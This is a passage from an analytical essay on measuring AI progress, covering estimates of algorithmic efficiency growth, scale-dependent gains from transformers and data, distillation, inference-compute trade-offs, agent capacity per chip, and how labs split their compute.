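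The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides more recent evidence. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on the same hardware, eight Nvidia chips. The contest began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. The time was down to 95.2 seconds by February 2026, according to *Aster* (2026), a paper about an AI research system that set one of the records. That is a 28-fold speedup, or almost sevenfold a year.

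In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found that nearly all of the speedrun's gain came from using fewer operations, rather than from keeping the chips busier, which wouldn't count towards A. Other software improvements contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The speedrun therefore measures A fairly cleanly for one small model. METR (2026) cautions that training a model with 124 million parameters probably differs greatly from training a leading model with more than 100 billion.

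### The falling cost of GPT-2

The falling cost of matching OpenAI's GPT-2 provides a check over a longer period. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, using 32 of Google's chips for a week. By January 2026, his program nanochat could train a model with a slightly higher average score on 22 tests in about three hours, for $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

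This fall in cost is partly due to cheaper hardware, so A must have risen more slowly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, roughly breaks the 600 down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from software that makes better use of the chips, 5 from better learning methods and 8 from better data. Only the last two belong in A. Together they make a 40-fold rise, or about 1.7 times a year, the same rate as in the AlexNet study.

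GPT-2 was among the best language models of 2019, so the comparison measures catch-up, yet the rate is far below Scher's. One reason may be that GPT-2 is a modest target. Many of the later gains in Scher's index, such as training models to reason, do little for a model that small. The rate also depends on how much effort people put in. Karpathy says that many of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun, so much of the seven-year gain probably arrived after 2024, when people began competing to train such models quickly.

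### Why the range is still wide

In a 2026 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reviewed most of this evidence and estimated that A grows about 10 times a year, counting both pre-training and post-training. His 80% interval was 2 to 50, and he said his answer might change from day to day. He also reported that recalculating the 2024 estimate with updated data left the central figure at 3 but widened its 95% interval to between 1.5 and 64.

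| Estimate | Evidence | Growth of A per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3 times | 1.5–64 (95%, updated) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6 times | 1–50 across three model groups |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | METR time horizons | 3.5 times | 2–37 (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Catch-up on a benchmark index, with other evidence | 20 times | 2–200 (80%) |
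| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Small experiments extended to large runs | 2.2 times | – |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement from the published estimates | 10 times | 2–50 (80%) |

Ho's figure is higher than most of the measurements partly because few of them capture post-training well. He cites an estimate that reasoning training improved the first reasoning models' results on some science and mathematics tests as much as roughly ten times more training compute would have. That was a single jump, and labs publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to work out a yearly trend.

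A tenfold gain per year is hard to believe over long periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that changes in model design could explain so large a gain. He thinks better data, and methods that help more at larger scales, account for most of it.

Labs also rarely disclose how much compute they used in pre-training, and leaving out models without reliable estimates can change the result. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level in Scher's data, and it plausibly took less compute than Grok 3. Because o1 had no reliable compute estimate, Grok 3 became the starting point for that level, which made the later fall in compute look steeper.

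With so few models, a single pair can produce an absurd estimate of the rate of improvement. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues point out that a careless calculation would turn this into a yearly efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. The two labs had probably differed in efficiency all along, as Whitfill's objection would suggest.

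People inside the labs have better data, but they may count different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was rising about 4 times a year. The February 2026 essay suggests that his figure includes some double counting. If a lab buys more chips and they spend more time waiting for one another, engineers may have to work hard just to restore the old level of use. Amodei might count that work as a gain in efficiency, although the extra operations already appear in T.

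In a separate 2025 paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in the price of running models at a fixed benchmark score came from cheaper hardware and how much from better algorithms. For openly available models, better algorithms lowered the price about threefold a year. Tadepalli points out that this is close to the rate for pre-training. The agreement makes a rate of several times a year more credible, though the two figures measure different kinds of efficiency.

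If training compute grows fourfold a year, Ho's interval for efficiency growth implies that effective compute grows between 8-fold and 200-fold a year. Efficiency would account for a third of that growth at the low end and about three quarters at the high end. In Tadepalli's simulations of whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people, the rate of efficiency progress contributed 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other input.

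The labs may already have much better estimates. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that they measure their algorithmic progress every few months and urges them to publish the results.

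## Where multiplying compute by efficiency misleads

Multiplying A by T accurately summarizes progress only if better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. On a chart of capability against training compute, the lines for the old and new methods are then parallel. If the new line is steeper, the gap widens as compute grows, so A has no single value.

Suppose an old method and a new one both score 100 on a test when a lab trains with 10²⁰ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with the old method and 15 with the new one.

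| Training compute, new method | Score | Compute the old method would need | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 100 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 |
| 10²² FLOP | 130 | 10²³ FLOP | 10 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 |

A lab adopts the new method and then raises its training compute from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP without improving anything else. Its compute grows 10,000-fold, but its effective compute grows a million-fold, because the old method would need 10²⁶ FLOP to score 160. The remaining factor of 100 looks like progress in methods. If forecasters use the new method as their reference instead, A stays at 1 and effective compute grows only 10,000-fold.

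Scaling laws lead to a general formula. Write b_old and b_new for the exponents that describe how fast the loss above the floor falls with compute. Setting the two losses equal gives

compute the old method needs = constant × T^(b_new / b_old)

and dividing by T gives the efficiency gain:

A = constant × T^(b_new / b_old − 1)

If the exponents are equal, T cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. Otherwise, A depends on T, and the choice of reference date affects growth rates as well as totals.

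### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether real lines are parallel. In experiments with small models, they compared transformers, the 2017 design behind almost all current language models, with the older LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once.

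The researchers began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. Most components made little difference. Newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate, for example, changed efficiency by less than 5%. A newer way of encoding word order raised efficiency by 44%, and replacing an older optimiser, the rule for updating a model's parameters, with the now standard AdamW raised it by 67%.

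Gundlach and colleagues also found that the separate gains did not multiply. Four improvements to the transformer should together have raised efficiency 3.55 times, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. With the switch from LSTMs included, multiplication predicted a gain of 21.7 times and the experiment gave 7.9. They suspect that components work best with others of their own generation, so a single old part harms a modern model more than it harmed models of its own time. Multiplying the individual savings from a lab's innovations will probably overestimate A.

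To see how the gains change with scale, researchers trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million. They used the same web text for both designs and tuned the learning rates separately for each. The final experiments took three days on eight 2017-model Nvidia chips. The largest runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while GPT-3's training used about 300,000 times as much.

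The fitted exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these values, A in the formula is proportional to T^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the first version of the study, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. A revision in November 2026 raised these gains to 7.9 and 29. Extending the lines to the compute typical of leading models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77.

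The other large scale-dependent innovation is a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers gave the influential advice to put most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found with a model called Chinchilla that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues used published scaling laws, without training new models, to calculate how much compute the newer approach saves. Their formula gives almost no saving at 10¹⁹ FLOP and a saving of about sevenfold at 10²³. The older advice therefore wasted little compute until models became very large, which helps explain why the mistake lasted two years.

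Gundlach and colleagues now estimate that all the innovations they considered add up to a 3,360-fold efficiency gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, down from 6,930-fold at 10²³ FLOP in the first version of their paper. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Dozens of other ideas published over the period either saved little compute or fell outside the study.

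### Compute growth counted again

If efficiency rises because training compute rises, multiplying the two counts some of the growth in compute twice. When training compute grows fourfold a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of 4^0.39, or about 1.7, each year. That matches the entire yearly efficiency gain in the AlexNet study, and it requires no new ideas after 2017.

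Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of transformers, all using the same methods but trained with more compute each year. The efficiency of these models rises 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but the same models stay twice as efficient as a plainer transformer.

Leading labs trained with more compute almost every year, so the data behind the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues couldn't easily separate the effect of later methods from that of larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which uses the first version of Gundlach's figures, puts the efficiency gain over LSTMs from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did historically. The gain would have been 155-fold if every model had been held to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and most of that smaller gain came from the transformer itself.

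The gains from other innovations may also depend on scale. A mixture-of-experts model contains many specialised groups of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues treated the efficiency gain from this design as constant and at most 2 times, but Forethought cites one estimate of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and another of 20 times at 10²⁰, with both gains growing with compute. Reinforcement learning probably also works better at scale, because training can reward a model only if it sometimes succeeds at the task. Nobody has measured how that gain changes with compute.

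Some efficiency gains shrink as models get larger. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that the speedup of newer optimisers over AdamW falls to only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A lab that measured the speedup on a small model and multiplied it by its full training compute would overestimate its effective compute.

### Extending the lines

The transformer's advantage grows within the range of the experiments, so the evidence that these lines aren't parallel doesn't depend on extrapolation. However, estimating the size of the gain in large models does require extrapolation. Even the revised estimate is for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about four orders of magnitude more compute than the largest runs used.

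Small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the estimated gain over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they required the altered line to pass through the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they did not. Even the narrower range spans a factor of more than 70. It is the fairer test because the other calculation also changes the predicted losses for models they had trained.

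The fits are precise, with a margin of at most 0.001 on each exponent. A greater source of doubt is whether anyone knows how to train a large LSTM well. Researchers spent years learning to scale transformers, and the Chinchilla correction shows that they got an important setting wrong for part of that time. Very few tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers or change the slope. They point to a simple older optimiser that researchers long considered much worse than Adam for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made it perform almost as well.

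Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, doubts that scale-dependence explains everything, because the slopes might change at larger scales. He also notes that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains that come from scaling up can't explain that improvement, but better data might.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

The usual definition of algorithmic efficiency, A, includes gains from better data, but the name suggests cleverer training methods, when much of the progress may have come from the data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it mostly did, at least since about 2022. He mainly compares two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Qwen3 is far more capable, although their designs are nearly identical. Llama 2 was trained mostly on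 ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of artificial text about mathematics, code and general knowledge, much of it resembling the tests used to compare models.

Millidge presented this as a judgement from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute. Patel and Han did this for 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year, they took one public training recipe (from GPT-2 to OLMo 2) and one public dataset (from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb), then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions.

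At the largest budget, better data improved results as much as 12 times more compute would have, and better recipes as much as 3.7 times more. On a logarithmic scale, data provided about two thirds of the gain. But the two factors don't multiply. Their product is 44, whereas changing both the recipe and the data from 2019 to 2025 versions raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores, but this evidently doesn't guarantee that savings in compute will multiply.

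The experiment probably overstates the importance of data for the largest models, because small models have little capacity to spare for poor text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with enough compute and at least 330 million parameters. Models of that size even learned something from documents whose words were in random order.

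Filtering puts a model ahead at small scales, but the two lines cross at larger ones. An efficiency gain measured before the crossing would be a loss after it. But the crossing may be far off for leading labs. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on a 240-trillion-token archive without filters could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP, far more than any lab has used. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so their prediction is even more of an extrapolation than the LSTM estimate.

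Some evidence suggests that data still matters at intermediate scales. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia's experiments with 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens (about 5 × 10²² FLOP). Average scores on ten tasks were 60.1, 57.0 or 53.2, depending on which of three filtered web datasets the model used. That spread was larger than the gain from the new design feature the paper proposes. But Gundlach and colleagues, who ran no data experiments themselves, cite a comparison in which most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency.

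In the February 2026 revision of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to about a 10-fold gain, or only about 30% a year. His earlier guess was 3- to 5-fold. He separately counts better data, methods for handling long documents, and software tuned to particular chips. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, but the 3.7-fold recipe gain that Patel and Han later measured is at least compatible with his figure, given how small their models were.

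Separating data from algorithms matters because gains from better data depend heavily on the test. In Patel and Han's experiment, the Pile, a varied dataset that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Their questions were mostly multiple choice, in English, and tested little of what the Pile added. A programming test might have reversed the order. Millidge similarly expects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008. The efficiency multiplier A is therefore high for the abilities that developers paid to improve and may be below 1 for others, but a single value for effective compute doesn't show this difference.

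Data is also a separate input with its own costs and limits. *GATE* leaves data out, so it could predict automation too early if suitable data becomes scarce. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web archive, and better selection can improve a dataset only so much.

### Distillation and the missing teacher

Distillation can look efficient even when it wastes compute, because the usual count leaves out the training of the larger teacher model, as with DistilBERT. Suppose a teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and its small student took 10²⁴, while ordinary training would have needed 5 × 10²⁴ to produce an equally good small model. The student looks five times as efficient, but training both models took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice what ordinary training would have needed.

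Distillation does save compute if the teacher has other uses. Training ten such students and one teacher would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, ignoring the compute for running the teacher. Training ten models in the ordinary way would take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2.5 times as much. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found the same pattern in experiments with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation saved compute if a suitable teacher already existed or would serve more than one purpose, but if a lab had to train a teacher for a single student, training the small model directly was better.

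The saving also disappeared above a certain amount of student compute, where ordinary training did as well as distillation. This threshold was higher for larger students. A teacher that was too strong could make the student worse. The gain from distillation, like the gain from filtering, therefore varies with scale.

Epoch AI points out that if the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation can reproduce its abilities with less compute but doesn't let another run of 10²⁵ FLOP exceed them. Effective compute doesn't distinguish between reproducing existing abilities with less compute and reaching new ones with the same compute. It counts a tenfold rise in A from distillation as if it were the ability to train a frontier model with ten times more compute.

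### New abilities and steps that can't run side by side

Sometimes an old method levels off below a new model's capability, so no amount of compute would let it catch up. The efficiency multiplier A is then infinite or undefined. For example, a language model trained only on text can't learn to interpret photographs, however much text is used.

Even a finite figure for effective compute can be useless. Imagine a new kind of AI that gains as much from each doubling of compute as current methods gain from a thousandfold increase. A tenfold increase in its training compute would then raise effective compute on the old scale about ten-billion-fold, while researchers using the new approach might see their own efficiency rise only slowly. Both descriptions would be correct, but neither would be much help to a forecaster who didn't already know how steeply the new AI improved with compute.

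*GATE* lists a related weakness in its use of a single efficiency number, which combines two kinds of advance. Some advances reduce the compute needed for tasks that AI can already do, and others make new tasks possible while saving little compute on the old ones. Dates for automation based on this number could therefore be too early or too late. Epoch AI kept the single number because the relationship between the two kinds of advance is too poorly understood to model.

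Effective compute also treats every operation as interchangeable, although some can't start until others finish. Training updates a model in steps, each of which starts from the result of the last. A lab can divide the work within a step among more chips, but it can't start the next step early. If a run needs a million steps and moving data between chips makes each one take at least ten seconds, training takes a minimum of almost four months, regardless of how many chips the lab buys.

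*GATE* cites research suggesting that limits of this kind could severely restrict training beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Near those limits, a tenfold better method and ten times as many chips would no longer be equivalent, even though they raise A times T by the same amount. The better method could shorten the run or fit a better model into the same time, while many of the extra chips might sit idle. The comparison of LSTMs and transformers has a smaller version of this problem. Because an LSTM processes a passage in order, it makes poor use of chips designed for parallel work, so counting operations understates the transformer's practical advantage.

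### When the approximation is good enough

*GATE* defends effective compute on the grounds that few other factors predict AI progress at scale as well. This defence is strongest for comparisons over short spans between models of the same general kind. Besides LSTMs and modern transformers, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with components typical of 2017. The exponent for these older transformers was 0.089, close to the 0.093 for modern ones. Between the two transformer designs, a fourfold increase in compute changes A by only about 6%, and a hundredfold increase changes it by about 23%. Between LSTMs and modern transformers, the same increases change A by factors of about 1.7 and 6.

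A forecaster comparing two transformers released a year apart can therefore treat A as constant without much error, provided that the developers used similar kinds of data and neither model learned from a teacher whose compute was left out. The error from non-parallel lines would be small compared with the uncertainty in published estimates of A. Mixture-of-experts designs and reinforcement learning could increase this error, since both probably help more at larger scales. Using a recent reference date reduces it.

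Over longer periods, the product can still give a good forecast if compute keeps growing as it has before. A forecaster may credit new ideas with gains that came from scaling up a few old ones, but the total will be about right as long as both continue together. The mistake distorts the forecast when compute growth slows. Using the first version of Gundlach's figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency relative to LSTMs doubled about every 7 months along the historical path of compute, and would have doubled about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Anyone forecasting a pause in compute growth, or asking whether AI-driven research could speed up without more chips, needs a figure for fixed compute, which most published estimates of A don't provide.

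## Compute spent when a model runs

A model's effective compute stops changing when its training ends, but what the model then achieves also depends on the compute used to run it. With more of this inference compute, a developer can let the model work longer on one task or run more copies of it at once.

### Thinking longer about one task

Letting models work longer became a standard way to improve results after OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in late 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which helps it break a problem into parts and catch its own mistakes. Each step adds tokens, which take more compute to generate. OpenAI's announcement showed that o1's score on a hard mathematics test rose with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used for each answer.

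In a 2023 study for Epoch AI, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated that a developer could cut training compute by about one order of magnitude and keep similar performance by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. On a chart with training compute on one axis and inference compute on the other, the combinations that reach the same capability form an L-shaped curve. A developer can swap one kind of compute for the other near the bend, but not along the arms, where more of one no longer makes up for too little of the other.

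Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, condensed the trade-off into a rule of thumb:

effective OOMs = OOMs of pre-training + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

Under this rule, using 100 times more inference compute on a task adds 1.4 orders of magnitude, so the model performs as if it had received 25 times more pre-training. The 0.7 is near the middle of a wide range. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) estimates that ten times more inference compute is worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training. The hundredfold increase could therefore be worth 9 to 100 times more pre-training.

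The rule assumes a constant exchange rate, although Ord notes that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. The rule also averages over very different tasks. Extra thinking helps most on problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as some in mathematics and programming, and on problems that take people a long time. The model must also be able to use the extra tokens. Ord doubted that a model at GPT-4's level could do much with 100,000 times more inference compute unless researchers first found better ways to use it.

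A newer measurement seems to confirm the rule. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped published benchmark results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models used, and concluded that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. Each order of magnitude of inference compute therefore saves about 0.71 orders of magnitude of training compute, almost exactly Ord's figure.

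The match is less close than it appears. In the main example, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. That is a 14-fold difference, or 1.2 orders of magnitude instead of 1.4. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and so takes less compute per token. If both groups had followed the Chinchilla advice, the models with less training would have had about a third as many parameters, and inference FLOP would have differed only about 4.5-fold. The two groups may also differ in the quality of their methods, which would distort the comparison in an unknown direction.

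Comparing two models from the same developer removes some of these problems. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much compute to train. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each extra token also raised its score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more per token. The larger model generally gained more per token on harder benchmarks, so extra tokens are probably a poor substitute for training compute when problems are hard, which is when developers would most like to use them.

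In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off as models used more tokens, but on most of the tests newer models could use more tokens before this happened.

### One large bill or many small ones

A developer trains a model once, but longer thinking uses extra compute on every task. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP uses 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per task, enough for 100,000 tokens if it has 10¹¹ active parameters. Ord's rule implies that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could do equally well with 27 times as much inference compute. The smaller training run saves 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but every task then uses an extra 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which cancels the saving after about 170 million tasks. A lab with a few thousand hard research problems would therefore use less total compute with the smaller training run and longer thinking, while a company with hundreds of millions of users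 would use less with the larger training run.

Heavy use also gives developers a reason to train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla guidelines recommend. Reaching a given capability this way takes more training compute, but the model then uses less compute per token when it runs. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the typical model's size, relative to the Chinchilla optimum, has been halving about every 15 months. This trend lowers measured algorithmic efficiency (A), which counts only training compute, even when the developer saves compute overall.

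Longer thinking can cancel out the benefit of cheaper tokens. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) analysed 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of a token from a model of constant quality roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices fell. The estimate for tokens depends partly on how Zhu measures quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, compared with a total fall of 0.73.

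Other estimates show a much faster decline. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model to reach each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, and the median cost fell 73-fold a year. A weighted average of the same data gave 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without one outlying score level. These estimates may differ from Zhu's partly because the cheapest way to reach an old score can become much cheaper while typical prices change little. They are also based on prices, so they reflect profit margins and hardware costs as well as efficiency.

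### Counting the copies

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and gets 10% of that speed when running a model. Together the chips perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 = 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

A model with 10¹¹ active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token, so the lab can generate 5 × 10⁷ tokens a second. If each agent works at 50 tokens a second, the lab can run a million agents, or ten per chip. Halving the compute per token, for instance with a model that is just as good but has half as many active parameters, would double the number to two million on the same chips.

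The lab could instead use the same compute for longer thinking. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times more inference, the chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. The million agents would then do the work of 10,000.

The 10% in the example is well below the 40% that a training run might reach. To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore process many users' requests together, so one fetch serves them all. Larger batches produce more tokens in total, but each user gets them more slowly. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from tests of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 61 times as many,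 48,929 tokens a second, but only 32 for each user.

Context length, the amount of text an agent is working with, matters even more. The figure of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text, and the chip also has to keep a record of that text in memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the world's AI chips could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, using a model similar to the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. Context length accounts for the whole 40-fold range. At 50 tokens a second per agent, the chips could run between 10 million and 400 million agents.

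Direct tests avoid some of this guesswork. Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a system and measures how many agents the system can run at once while keeping each acceptably fast. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for Nvidia's GB300 and 1.4 for the older H200. The worked example's figure of ten per chip falls between them. Nvidia attributes the GB300's lead to a design that links 72 chips closely together, an advantage that would not show up in a count of each chip's operations.

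In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) applied this kind of count to the chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 to 2027. They projected the supply of chips from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component, and multiplied it by the number of agents per chip. They estimated that these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Agents can run around the clock, so 1.9 billion of them could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. This comparison doesn't account for the speed or quality of the work.

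### Effective inference compute

Effective inference compute is the compute for running models multiplied by how efficiently it is used. Like effective compute, it needs a reference date, and it equals the inference compute that the models and software of that date would have needed to do the same work. In the worked example, halving the cost per token doubles effective inference compute with the same number of chips. The quality of the work has to stay the same, or a lab could inflate the figure by switching to a small, bad model.

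Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu call this quantity simply "effective compute" in their 2025 work on whether a shortage of compute could hold back automated AI research. A lab that doubles the number of chips running its agents doubles effective compute in their sense but leaves A times T unchanged.

The hardware side of effective inference compute has recently grown much faster than the number of operations the hardware can perform. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its compute capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6.

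Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* measures compute capacity by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations each type of chip can perform by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. To measure the capacity to run agents, Li combined the sales data with Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index, which includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 while peak compute grew by a factor of 2.6, so the average unit of peak compute became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

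Such figures depend on the workload. Epoch AI's study of a possible compute crunch, which modelled a range of context lengths, found inference capacity "more than tripling each year". The 4.6 measures hardware, so savings from better models should come on top. If those savings are about threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated from the prices of openly available models, effective inference compute would be growing roughly 14-fold a year. That figure is for the whole world, and the number of agents at a single lab could grow much faster if the lab gave them a larger share of its chips.

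### Why none of this appears in A times T

Running a finished model for longer, or on more chips, changes neither A nor T, because both describe only its training. Longer reasoning can still distort estimates of A, which was one of Shah's objections to Scher's catch-up figures. Suppose a forecaster tests one model twice, with ten times as much inference compute the second time, and calculates effective compute from the scores. By Ord's rule, the second test would make the model look five times more efficient to train. Forecasters can avoid this by holding inference compute fixed, but benchmark results for reasoning models often come from tests that used very different amounts.

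Inference compute can also improve a later model through its training data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go, used a neural network to suggest moves and a search through thousands of possible continuations to choose among them. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the choices made with search, and repeated the process. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network alone had gained some of the benefit of search and was about as strong as a human professional.

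Labs may be doing something similar with language models. Ord cites reports that OpenAI trained o3 on data from many runs of o1. The usual count leaves out the compute an earlier model uses to generate training data, just as it leaves out the teacher's compute in distillation, so the new model's A looks higher.

Extra copies don't affect the measure even in these indirect ways, because capability (C) describes what one copy can do. North's additional agents can raise its effective compute only if they find better training methods and North then trains a new model with those methods.

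## How AI labs divide their compute

North and South differ only in how they divide their chips. Outsiders know only roughly how real labs divide theirs, and until 2026 most of what they knew came from press reports about OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* uses such reports to conclude that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of the company's research compute that year.

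If all research compute outside final training counts as experimental compute (E), these two findings also limit the other shares. Experiments used 90% of research compute and more than half of all compute, so research used more than 50 / 0.9, or about 56%, of the total. That leaves less than 44% for customers. Final training used the remaining 10% of research compute, which is between about 6% and 10% of the total.

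For every operation that counted towards the training compute (T) of a released model, OpenAI used about nine on research that effective compute leaves out. The ratio depends partly on which year is measured, because a lab may train its largest model in one year and mostly run experiments in the next.

In 2025, labs split their compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers. Total compute was growing so fast that an activity could receive a smaller share and still get more chips. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, a lab could halve final training's share of its budget within a year and still spend 50% more on it.

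Estimates of labs' total compute now cover more labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI that include research, training and inference. The *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the figures cover the chips a developer uses rather than those it owns, because some developers mainly rent from other companies.

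The shares are harder to estimate from outside because a lab can change them without buying or renting anything. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with Anthropic's chief financial officer, describes how Anthropic can move compute between developing models, speeding up internal product work and serving customers.

### A hundredfold rise from an unknown base

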